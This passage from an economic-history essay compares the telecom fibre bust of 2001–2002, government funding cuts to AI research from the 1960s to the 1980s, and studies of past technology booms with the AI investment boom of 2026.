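In early October Global Crossing told investors that it had "ample liquidity" and about $2.4 billion in cash, and that it would cut spending further to match its lower revenue expectations. It lost $3.4 billion in the last quarter it reported before the bankruptcy, according to Finextra. Legere, who had just taken over, cut the workforce from nearly 14,000 to 5,000 and looked for new money from banks and investors. The company could not raise enough in time and filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002. It then owed creditors $12.4 billion, CBS News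 reported. Two Asian companies offered $750 million for a majority stake, under a plan that left existing shareholders with nothing. Other international network builders, including 360networks and Viatel, had also earned too little revenue to service their debts, according to Lightwave's *World shrinks for struggling Global Crossing* (2002).

WorldCom, the country's second-largest long-distance company and the owner of UUNET, owed $30 billion when John Sidgmore, the former head of UUNET, became chief executive in April 2002. Its fraud became public on 25 June, when it disclosed that it had misstated its earnings by billions of dollars. Without reliable accounts, it could no longer sell bonds, and it lost new financing that Sidgmore said had been hours away. It filed for bankruptcy on 21 July, the biggest corporate bankruptcy in history at that time, according to Government Technology.

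The immediate cause of WorldCom's collapse was therefore the closing of the debt market rather than a bad quarter of sales. Powell argued that some telecom companies had turned to fraud to hide businesses that were already failing. If that was true of WorldCom, poor revenue came first there too, and false accounts kept lenders from noticing sooner.

### The fall in investment and the unused fibre

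Noam (2006) reports that telecom companies' capital investment fell by half worldwide, their shares lost $4 trillion in value and the equipment industry collapsed. In the US, almost 500,000 people had lost their jobs by July 2002. Customers noticed much less, since bankrupt companies kept their networks running. Powell reported that regulators had avoided all but minor service disruptions in 23 recent bankruptcies.

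In a 2003 paper, Odlyzko found that traffic was still close to doubling each year after the crash. The technology worked, but the companies that had built it still lost their investors' money.

By Odlyzko's figures, potential capacity grew 500-fold from 1997 to 2001 while demand grew fourfold, so the share in use fell to roughly 1/125 of its earlier level. Even if the networks had been full in 1997, less than 1% of their potential capacity was in use four years later. Potential capacity is what the fibres could have carried with the newest equipment on every one, which nobody had installed. The share of fibres carrying no traffic was smaller than the share of potential capacity left unused, because a fibre with old equipment can be busy and still use little of its potential.

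Demand would have had to grow 125-fold to bring utilization back to its 1997 level. Internet traffic reached 125 times its 2001 level between 2011 and 2012, according to the traffic series in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*. The comparison is rough because equipment kept improving, but it is consistent with IEEE ComSoc's account. In that account, much of the fibre sat unused for over a decade, until video streaming and other new uses absorbed much of the surplus in the early 2010s. Streaming companies and their viewers benefited from cheap capacity that earlier investors had paid for. Traffic growth has since slowed. At internet exchanges, where networks exchange traffic, it was 23% in 2023 and 17% in 2024, according to *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025).

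### Bad forecasts or fear of rivals

Telecom companies raced each other. In Washington, D.C., they dug so many trenches for parallel cables that the mayor temporarily banned the work, Gerena reported in a Richmond Federal Reserve magazine. Odlyzko thought the race was encouraged by the myth that internet traffic was growing 16-fold a year. With growth that fast, the first company into a market might gain a lead that nobody could overcome, so almost any price would seem worth paying. Powell said that companies later fought for market share, hoping to be among the survivors.

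But the established local telephone companies, which had the most to lose, did not speed up their building much. Galbi's table of fibre mileage shows that they added between 1.5 and 2.1 million miles each year from 1993 to 1999, with no sharp rise after the 1996 act. New local companies added about 275,000 miles in 1995 and 1.7 million in 1999. Most of the increase in local telecom came from these newcomers, which had no older business to protect, whereas established companies with territory to defend carried out most of the expansion in the railway boom. The established telephone companies may still have been afraid, since they could have defended themselves in other ways, such as buying rivals or upgrading equipment.

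Builders cut back once prices fell, which also suggests that they had expected to make money from the networks. Companies announced many more undersea cables than they built. Global Crossing still reported $2.4 billion in cash when it said it would cut spending to match lower revenue. This is not conclusive, because its core network was almost finished and it had large debts to service. Still, mistaken revenue forecasts explain more of the telecom boom than fear of rivals does. The forecasts may also have created some of that fear by making a small delay look fatal.

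### How far the comparison with AI holds

Unused fibre stays useful for much longer than AI chips do. Analysts cited by IEEE ComSoc expect most AI processors to be useful for three to five years. If demand for AI arrives ten years late, as it did for much of the fibre, the chips bought in 2026 will be worth almost nothing by then, although the buildings and power connections may still be useful. Investors would lose more of their money than they did on fibre, and the public would be left with less usable infrastructure. But a surplus of chips should not hold prices down for as long as a surplus of fibre. In 2002, Odlyzko similarly expected the surplus of optical equipment and routers to be less of a problem than the surplus of fibre, partly because the equipment became obsolete sooner.

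One important difference is that AI companies have so far struggled to get enough capacity, whereas the fibre networks had plenty to spare. Predictions of a glut have been wrong before. In June 2024 the investor David Cahn wrote that the shortage of AI chips was almost over, according to Constellation Research's *The generative AI buildout, overcapacity and what history tells us*, but cloud companies have since greatly increased their spending. However, telecom executives also believed they faced a shortage. Crowe was still predicting one in 2000, and by mid-2001 customers were waiting for prices to fall. Figures on how much capacity was in use would have been a better guide than executives' forecasts.

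A jump in efficiency could also hurt AI companies, as better optics hurt the owners of older cables. The newsletter writer Sharp (2026) expects this in *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past*. But it would hurt them only if demand grew more slowly than costs fell. Legere said that rising demand for bandwidth had more than made up for falling prices for years, until 2001. Cheaper computing may lead people to use much more AI, especially since they can already reach it over an ordinary internet connection and don't have to wait for last-mile connections to be built.

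Today's largest AI builders are also much richer than the telecom builders were. Ren and Reinicke (2026), in *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?*, note that the AI giants carry less debt relative to their earnings than WorldCom did, though they wrote before three of the four hyperscalers had negative free cash flow. If AI sales disappoint, a hyperscaler can cut construction and rely on income from its older businesses, which Global Crossing could not do. The telecom failures are a better guide to what might happen to companies such as CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy AI chips and rents them out.

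## The first cuts to AI research, 1966–1974

Until the 1980s AI had almost no customers. Governments, above all the American military, paid for nearly all the research, so falling sales or a loss of credit could not end it the way they later ended the telecom boom. The period shows what happens when a technology disappoints a funder motivated mainly by security.

### Why the military paid

AI began with private money. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (National Academies Press) reports that the Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and that IBM researchers took part. But around 1960 an internal IBM report argued against broad support for AI. The Air Force and Navy were already funding much of the academic work, and from 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (later DARPA) was the main funder.

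J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of DARPA's computing office, justified funding AI by calling it a key to better command-and-control systems, which commanders use to follow events and direct their forces. But he left researchers largely free to choose their problems. Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives.

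The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, why the field depended so heavily on government. A handful of laboratories did most of the work, needed expensive computers, and produced nothing with clear commercial potential. They had to persuade a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations.

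### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

US agencies started paying for machine translation in the mid-1950s, mainly to read Soviet science. They eventually wanted translations that read as if an American scientist had written them. A 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM was encouraging. It produced clean sentences such as "TNT is prepared from coal", but its builders had designed it for a small set of chosen sentences.

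In 1963 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) includes four systems' machine translations of a Russian article on space biology. One system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". Two printed "onion/bow" for a word that can mean either. In a test on physics texts, people who read the Air Force system's raw output took 21% longer than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

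Human editors could correct the output, but then the machine lost its advantage.

| Source | Price per 1,000 words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine translation, edited | $36 | 109 days on average |
| Air Force outside contractors | $33 | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $16 | 15 days for 50 pages |

The machine price leaves out overheads and the cost of the equipment. The last price is per 1,000 English words and the others are per 1,000 Russian words, but this difference in units is too small to explain the gap in price. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency, had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 of them in an average month.

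ALPAC concluded that there was "no emergency in the field of translation". It found no intelligence organisation asking for more money for human translation, and it heard that analysts would not have had time to use more material. The agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years, while the government's entire translation bill was about $13 million a year. The committee accepted the security purpose but found that human translators were already serving it more cheaply. It added that it might have taken a different view if there had been a pressing need.

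The committee wanted some research to continue. Pierce recommended $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language. This was more than the agencies had spent on machine translation, which averaged about $2 million a year. But Troike wrote in *The Future of MT* (1976) that the report led to the "virtual elimination" of government support for machine translation. Hutchins wrote in *ALPAC* (1996) that the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years.

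The ALPAC report seems to have ended a programme that its sponsors already doubted. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that sponsors had been reducing their funding for four or five years. Georgetown's project, which ALPAC criticised by name, received no funding after 1963, according to Hutchins, while projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued until 1972 and 1975 respectively. Hutchins also puts spending on American machine-translation research at $12–13 million, less than ALPAC's total, which included computer equipment, conferences and the cost of the committee itself.

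Researchers objected at once. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, told Nelson that the committee had never discussed the subject with its members, and predicted freely usable machine translation within four to five years. His forecast was far too optimistic. A better objection came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where 16 to 20 scientists regularly used unedited machine translations. They were satisfied because the translations arrived quickly, though they cost as much as human ones. Hutchins adds that ALPAC considered only the US government's need to read Russian, and unfairly compared general systems, two of them still prototypes, with the 1954 demonstration. But Hutchins agrees that the quality was too poor to justify the money, and Troike thought the cut timely because the existing programmes had largely run out of ideas.

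### The Mansfield Amendment

By the late 1960s, during the Vietnam War, many Americans worried that the military had too much influence over universities. Senator Mike Mansfield's amendment, section 203 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), barred the Defense Department from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The amendment applied to all fields and was not a judgement on AI.

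The department's own agencies decided which projects qualified. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a review by Congress's auditors, found that the Army, Navy and Air Force had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects. Those projects had $8.8 million in funding that year, about 2% of the basic research budget, and officials cancelled only $2.2 million of that funding outright. They dropped a 14-year Navy study of tooth decay, an Air Force study of migrating swans and nearly all of the Air Force's nuclear physics research.

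DARPA disqualified none of its roughly 400 projects. Its managers had to name at least one military application for each. Officials in the military services told GAO that the right wording could make nearly any project look relevant. GAO's auditors doubted several of the applications DARPA claimed, including one for a $9.6 million project to build computer tools for behavioural scientists. DARPA's director had told the House Armed Services Committee that the agency had already reviewed all its projects in late 1967 and early 1968 to turn them towards defence where possible.

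The amendment changed the conditions on AI funding more than the amount. Funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much", according to National Academies Press, but DARPA asked for more interim reports and more tangible results. Lawrence Roberts, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1969, also gave AI its own budget line, which made it easier for the Pentagon and Congress to question.

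Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that the House had voted to drop the restriction for the following year. The later rule in the US Code (2016) requires only a "potential relationship" to a military function.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, commissioned a survey of AI from Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill offered only to describe how the field appeared to "a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion. According to Haigh, the council wanted grounds to cut funding for Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. If so, the survey is weak evidence that disappointing results caused the cut.

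Lighthill supported industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain. He opposed the more ambitious work meant to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence, and was especially critical of robotics. He suggested that any successes owed more to established disciplines than to AI.

Early AI programs did have a serious weakness. Methods that worked on small problems often failed on larger ones. A program that must consider ten options at each step has a million possible sequences after six steps and a trillion after twelve. Haigh notes that when researchers analysed their central problems in planning, reasoning and game playing, they found most of them fundamentally hard in this way. Pierce had given a similar warning about translation, where work with "miniature models of language" had been "seriously deceptive".

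The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) cont
ains the survey and comments from four researchers, including Michie. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, replied separately in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He pointed out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and named many authors but no specific papers. He mainly objected that Lighthill's categories left out what AI researchers should chiefly be doing, which was to study problem-solving in itself, apart from both its applications and the brain. McCarthy conceded that the field had faults, including too many papers that announced a computer had done something new without identifying the mechanism that made it possible.

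In the usual account, British support for AI then collapsed and foreign funders followed. Haigh thinks it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial laboratory had such wide effects, and gives no figure for the money lost. The US Defense Department did set up a panel, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. DARPA then moved money from robotics to work with a defined military mission, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute and others that had committed to robots.

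### DARPA's speech-understanding programme

In 1971 Roberts started a programme to build computers that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers reduced this to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people, with errors of meaning in fewer than 10% of cases. DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years, and Roberts intended to continue the programme for another five years.

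The teams demonstrated their systems in 1976. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled at the start exactly how to test the systems, and DARPA managers and researchers disagreed about whether the results counted. Some managers thought the programme had failed, and DARPA did not fund the second five years. Researchers received the full $15 million that DARPA had committed, but not the further funding they had hoped for, which was perhaps another $15 million.

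The research proved useful later. IBM kept working on speech, and DARPA returned to it in 1984 as part of a larger programme begun in response to competition from Japan. This time DARPA agreed the tests with researchers in advance. Dragon Systems used statistical methods that its founders had developed at Carnegie Mellon during the first programme, but its successful dictation software did not launch until 1997, which was too long a wait for a company with no other income.

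### How a security funder stops paying

The Cold War outlasted all of these decisions, so its end cannot explain them. Fear of the Soviet Union gave American officials a reason to want Soviet research in English, but it gave them no reason to prefer a machine to a translator. A state can therefore stop funding a technology while the fear that prompted the funding is as strong as ever, if officials decide that something else serves the purpose better or that the technology will take too long.

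Projects with measurable results were the most exposed to cuts. ALPAC could compare machine translation with human translators on price, speed and quality, and DARPA could test the speech systems against a required vocabulary and error rate. The big AI laboratories had a much vaguer military purpose and lost little in the Mansfield review, partly because DARPA was judging its own projects. A few cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a security motive protects research best when nobody can easily check whether the research is working.

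Agencies could also stop funding research at little cost, because they paid in instalments and could let a contract run out, as the Navy planned to do with 157 of the 219 projects it disqualified. Railway shareholders owed calls for years after share prices fell, and telecom companies owed interest on their debts, but a research sponsor owed little beyond the current contract. One review could therefore end a project without a market crash. The research groups had no sales revenue to replace a sponsor's funding, whereas the AI labs of 2026 have many paying customers.

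### Whether there was a first AI winter

People often call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first "AI winter". According to Wikipedia, the term dates from a public debate at a 1984 meeting of AI researchers, where Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned that the enthusiasm of the 1980s would end in disappointment. They predicted that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, and compared this to a nuclear winter.

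Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers, a special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. He suggests that the cuts fell hardest on a few elite laboratories, whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. In a sequel for Communications of the ACM, he argues that the real AI winter began when the government-funded boom of the 1980s ended.

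A field can attract more people while its grants shrink, so membership figures are weaker evidence about funding than grant records. DARPA's payments to the three leading universities hardly fell, which is better evidence against a general funding contraction. Machine translation in the US did lose most of its support, and robotics and speech research were also cut, but these cuts came from separate decisions about particular projects over about ten years.

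## The race with Japan: Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation, 1982–1993

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year plan to build computers capable of human-like reasoning. The United States and several European countries responded with programmes of their own, and AI became a matter of international competition. The field had lost several research programmes between 1966 and 1974, and by 1988 DARPA was cutting AI projects again, although American politicians still feared Japan. This episode is the closest historical test of whether fear of a rival state protects AI funding.

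### Japan's plan and the responses to it

Engineers at the time counted four generations of computers. The first used vacuum tubes, and the fourth used chips that each held an entire processor. MITI's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, aimed to build a machine that could draw conclusions through logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. Given the facts that Kyoto is in Japan and Japan is in Asia, and the rule that anything inside a place is also inside whatever contains that place, the machine can conclude that Kyoto is in Asia. A very large number of processors would draw such conclusions at once.

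Robert Cooper, who ran DARPA from 1981 to 1985, thought Japan mainly wanted machine translation, because its language put it at a constant disadvantage with Western countries. Others were much more alarmed, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American response. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of AI at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan was about to take over another American invention. Many computer scientists mocked Feigenbaum, but Congress took him seriously. In April 1983, Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper, "Look what they have done to us in the automotive industry," and said he expected the same to happen in computers. DARPA was asking for $50 million to start a programme, and Battista advised it to spend substantially more.

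| Programme | Who paid | Period | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japanese government | 1982–1992 | ¥50 billion ($400 million) |
| Strategic Computing | US Defense Department | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| Alvey | British government and industry | 1984–1990 | £350 million |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | US companies | from 1983 | $300 million in its first eight years |

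Japan had invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation, and a British delegation attended the conference in October 1981. ICL, the main British computer maker, was then negotiating with Fujitsu for its survival. Instead of joining, the British government set up the Alvey programme, which supported work on expert systems and similar software. Britain, which had produced the Lighthill report, was again spending public money on AI. Sweden and the European Community also founded research bodies in response to Japan.

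American companies responded to the Japanese plan by forming MCC, a research consortium. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, said that when he learned of the plan, "I got on the horn and started screaming." He wrote to the heads of computer companies, and early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, brought eighteen industry leaders together in Florida. Nineteen companies had joined by the time MCC opened in September 1983. The joining fee was $150,000 at first and later $1 million, and members then paid for the research they wanted. Fear of a common foreign rival led these companies to share costs, whereas the British railways had each built lines to keep the others out. Congress helped in 1984 by passing a law that reduced the antitrust damages such partners risked.

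### How DARPA used the fear of Japan

Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, had wanted a bigger research budget since he took the job in 1979, two years before the Japanese announcement. He believed that chips, parallel computers (machines with many processors working at once) and AI were ready for rapid progress. In his first proposal, in September 1982, he cited competition with Japan to justify the cost and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field".

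Yet Kahn and Cooper had both visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and on the wrong technical path. Cooper used the threat anyway, later admitting, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." The argument also changed with the audience. Kahn's draft of May 1983 presented the Soviet Union as the threat instead of Japan. The executive summary of the published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), does not mention Japan. It argues that American forces rely on computers to "hold the field against larger forces".

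Cooper insisted that the plan promise specific military products. Kahn thought nobody could predict such results, but the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* attributes much of Cooper's success in Washington to his willingness to try. Congress approved the programme in December 1983.

Congress therefore genuinely feared Japan, but at DARPA that fear was largely a sales argument. This may have mattered later, because officials who had never expected Japan to win had little reason to keep funding a disappointing AI project out of fear of Japan.

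### The three applications

DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. It chose three military applications that existing technology could not support, expecting their needs to "pull" the research along. Better chips would make faster parallel computers possible, and those computers would run the AI programs. The table shows which service each application was for (according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*) and what it needed from AI (according to Roland and Shiman).

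| Application | Service | AI it needed | One of its targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Army | Vision, expert systems | Cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h |
| Pilot's associate | Air Force | Speech recognition, expert systems | Simulate 100 seconds of events in 20 seconds |
| Battle management | Navy | Understanding of written English, expert systems | Plan operations using about 20,000 rules |

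An expert system is a program that applies rules its builders have collected from human specialists. In 1983 a typical one had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them per second. The land vehicle needed about 6,500 rules and had to apply 7,000 per second. Its vision system needed at least 10 billion instructions per second, about 250 times the speed of ordinary computers at the time.

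According to a draft of the plan, success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which nobody could schedule. DARPA started the applications at the same time as the research they were meant to use, so the companies building the applications had to start with technology they could already buy.

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the land vehicle, an eight-ton machine that navigated with a video camera and a laser range finder. Shadows, dirt on the tarmac, and the glitter of low autumn sun on polished pebbles in the road all confused it. Martin Marietta also had to stage so many public demonstrations that its engineers concentrated on passing the next one and had little time to test the universities' software. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle crossed open country on a route it had chosen itself, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. That November it averaged 14 km/h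 on a road and steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 km/h.

This met the year's targets, but the army had shown little interest. One officer complained that a huge, slow, white vehicle would be too easy to hit. A panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the project the day after the November demonstration, and DARPA dropped the remaining milestones. It cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase.

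The navy was much more interested in its own application, and navy staff helped to shape it. At Pearl Harbor an expert system called FRESH tracked the readiness of the Pacific Fleet's ships and helped officers assign them. By 1987 the navy used it routinely, and it did in 90 minutes work that took the staff 15 hours. A second system, aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, was promising but too slow to keep up with events. Carnegie Mellon's researchers had no security clearance, so the navy removed its secret information before returning the software to them, and they had to develop it with false data.

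The pilot's associate started later, in 1986, when DARPA awarded $22 million to two teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell. The companies paid half the cost themselves because they hoped for an advantage in the competition to build the air force's next fighter. They had a revenue motive even though the programme's public justification was fear of foreign rivals. In the autumn of 1987 the teams were still preparing for their first decisive demonstration.

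The underlying AI research had equally mixed results. Speech recognition did better than planned. By the end of the programme, systems could recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, with moderate background noise. Programs that interpreted written English also beat their targets. Computer vision fell furthest short. Two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, failed to build a general-purpose expert system that other teams could adapt, so each team had to write its own. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature.

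### Budget cuts and a new director

Strategic Computing received much less money than planned, even before anyone at DARPA turned against AI. The 1986 figure excludes $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

| Fiscal year | Planned | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102 million |
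| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |

The early shortfalls had little to do with AI's results. The 1985 budget fell short largely because DARPA had handed parts of the programme to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's project to defend against Soviet missiles. A new law to reduce the federal deficit then forced cuts across the government in 1986. Reagan exempted missile defence, so its share of the cuts fell on other military research, including Strategic Computing, despite fear of Japanese computers.

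Within Strategic Computing, these cuts hit computer hardware harder than AI. During 1986 the budget for new computer designs fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. The AI budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, then rose to $22.9 million in 1987.

That changed in the autumn of 1987, when Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. Schwartz had recently argued in an encyclopedia article that AI had found no unifying principles. He thought expert systems worked because clever programmers had narrowed the problem, and that each kind of reasoning might need its own program. If he was right, the general-purpose expert system that DARPA was paying for could not exist.

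On his first trip to the West Coast, Schwartz sat at one end of a hotel dining hall and called in each project leader to stand at the other end and justify the project's funding in fifteen minutes or less. Richard Fikes, who had led IntelliCorp's project, called the scene "Kafkaesque". Schwartz did not cancel IntelliCorp's and Teknowledge's contracts, but he told both companies not to expect full funding for the remaining work or any new money afterwards.

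His objection was technical, and later results largely supported it. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led Teknowledge's project and so had reason to disagree, wrote in 1993 that existing expert systems "had no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence", though he still thought they had a permanent place in industry.

### The commercial collapse

Private AI companies were in trouble by then for a different reason. Much of their software was written in Lisp, a language popular with AI researchers that ran slowly on ordinary computers, so Symbolics, Texas Instruments, Xerox and others sold Lisp machines, computers with hardware designed for the language. By 1988 the industry had built only about 7,000 of them.

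Workstations, powerful desktop computers for engineers and scientists, sold in much larger numbers than Lisp machines. Their makers could spread the cost of faster chips over many more customers, and programmers learned to make Lisp run well on them. For example, a Lisp machine that cost three times as much as a workstation and ran Lisp four times as fast would be the better buy. If the workstation then doubled in speed while the Lisp machine improved by a quarter, the Lisp machine would be only 2.5 times as fast at three times the price. Customers could switch to workstations within a year or two, even if they wanted as much AI software as before.

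Around 1987, faster workstations displaced Lisp machines, and the market for them collapsed. Cheaper general-purpose computers also overtook the specialized hardware of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which failed commercially. Planners also missed the larger shift to personal computers. According to Roland and Shiman, Kahn did not appreciate their importance, and competition in that market eventually funded far more research than DARPA's billion dollars did.

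Expert-system companies depended partly on Lisp machines, but they also had other problems. They released products more slowly than their investors had expected. Some customers wanted software in C, which ran well on ordinary computers. General Motors, which had invested in Teknowledge, insisted on C, but Teknowledge's DARPA contract did not allow the money to be spent on converting its product from Lisp. Teknowledge paid for the conversion itself, never managed to sell the product commercially, and merged with another firm in 1989. IntelliCorp survived mainly by writing custom systems.

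Expert systems remained in use after many of the companies that sold them were gone. In 1994 the US Commerce Department estimated the worldwide market for AI systems at about $900 million. So the collapse is better explained by buyers abandoning a particular kind of computer, and by investors expecting too much too soon, than by a lack of customers willing to pay for AI.

### Whether rivalry protected AI

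In 1987 and 1988, as private money was leaving AI, DARPA ended the land vehicle project and told its main expert-system companies to expect no new contracts. If fear of a rival state protects AI funding, the US government should have increased its support instead. The government still feared Japanese competition, and in 1987 it agreed to pay part of the cost of Sematech, a consortium set up to defend American chipmakers against Japan. This suggests that rivalry attracted money to AI but could not keep it there once results disappointed.

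Sematech also supports a second reading, in which rivalry protected funding for computing as a whole and officials merely moved money away from AI. Strategic Computing's total budget peaked in 1988. The missile-defence office also paid $209 million towards the programme's parallel computers by 1992. DARPA then moved a good part of the programme's money into a new programme, High Performance Computing, which kept the goal of much faster machines but dropped the goal of machine intelligence.

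The second reading fits the budgets better, though the 1988 total is weak evidence of Schwartz's effect because that budget year began just as he arrived. Congress decided how much to spend, partly with Japan in mind, and let DARPA's officials choose which technologies to fund. The officials could drop AI without appearing to give up on competing with Japan, because faster chips and parallel computers were also ways to compete. Dropping AI would have been harder if Congress had specifically feared falling behind in AI.

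Japan continued the Fifth Generation project for its full ten years despite poor commercial prospects. MITI had set out a ten-year plan at the start, whereas the Americans had to defend their programme in every annual budget. A long commitment may therefore have protected research better than fear of falling behind did, but a single project is weak evidence.

### DART and the claim that it repaid everything

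The best-known defence of DARPA's spending on AI concerns the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which the US military began using in 1991 to help schedule the transport of people and supplies. According to a widely repeated claim, by 1995 DART had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI over the previous thirty years. If so, DARPA had turned against AI shortly before the research paid for itself.

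The evidence for this is thin. The claim is usually traced to DARPA, which had paid for the research and had an obvious interest in its success. Checking it requires knowing what the same transport would have cost without DART, which can only be estimated, and how much DARPA had spent on AI since the 1960s, which depends on what counts as AI. Strategic Computing alone spent about $20 million on AI in 1986. At that rate, thirty years would cost $600 million, so DART would have had to save about $150 million a year from 1991 to 1995. DARPA's actual spending could be well above or below $600 million, because it spent less in the early years but also had other AI programmes in the 1980s. Savings on that scale are possible for an organisation that moves whole armies, but that does not establish that DART achieved them.

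Even if the savings estimate were accurate, it would not show that thirty years of AI research had paid off. DART also relied on ordinary databases, and much of the research DARPA had funded, such as computer vision, contributed nothing to it.

DART is better evidence that, after 1988, DARPA would still pay for AI when a military customer had a definite use for it. DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in 1991, and this time the army shared the cost.

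## What studies of many technology booms show

British railways, American telecoms and two periods of AI research are too few cases to show how often technology booms end badly, and people remember some of them because they ended badly. Several researchers have instead collected dozens or hundreds of booms and counted the outcomes. Most of those booms ended in a steep fall in share prices. This is good evidence about what investors earn, but much weaker evidence about whether construction stops, and almost no evidence about why companies were building.

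### How often booms end in a bust

William Gildea assembled the largest sample, nearly 800 technologies from the past three centuries. About 200 of them had a boom that required physical building. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four of these booms ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

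The 58% applies only to the booms that went bust, and half of those fell by less. If none of the other booms fell that far, about three in eight of all the booms lost 58% or more. That is still a high risk, but it is half what a quick reading of the two numbers suggests.

An earlier academic study used a different method and found bubbles about as often. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, looking for bubbles in the shares of the companies that brought them to market. It defined a bubble as a rapid rise in share prices followed by a decline, and used statistical tests to identify bubbles. It found them in 37 of the 51 cases (73%). Bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it, and when it made other products more valuable,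 as the smartphone did for apps.

Yet the innovating companies' shares beat the market from the beginning of the bubble to its end. Early buyers can come out ahead despite a crash. If a share rises from $100 to $300 and then falls 58%, it ends at $126, so someone who bought at $100 has made money while someone who bought at $250 has lost about half. The study also found that companies typically issued new shares during the bubble, and issued more when the bubble was larger. Investors therefore put in a lot of money at high prices, and the average dollar invested probably did worse than an early buyer's return suggests.

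Deutsche Bank's study, published around the start of December 2026, covers 19 technologies over more than 200 years, from railways to semiconductors. It examines five market signals that may show when trading in a technology's shares has peaked. The table lists the signals as 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026) describes them. The price-earnings ratio in the third row compares share prices with average profits over many years, usually ten, to smooth out good and bad years.

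| Signal | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The technology's leading shares double within two years | Present |
| They beat the rest of the market by at least 50% over the same period | Present |
| The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio exceeds 1.5 times its 20-year average | Present |
| An index weighted by company size beats an equally weighted one by 25% over two years | Absent |
| The number of leading shares doubles within three years | Absent |

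In past cycles with three signals, the median fall from peak to trough was 67%. The analysts quoted by Werther (2026) in *Achtung* added that more signals had made a sharp fall more likely, but that this history did not necessarily mean one was imminent.

The three signals that AI has triggered overlap heavily, and together they show little more than that AI shares have become much more expensive. If leading shares double while other shares rise 30%, the leaders have beaten the rest by more than 50%, and their price-earnings ratio has also risen unless profits have grown as fast. Any median taken from part of a list of 19 technologies also depends on very few cases.

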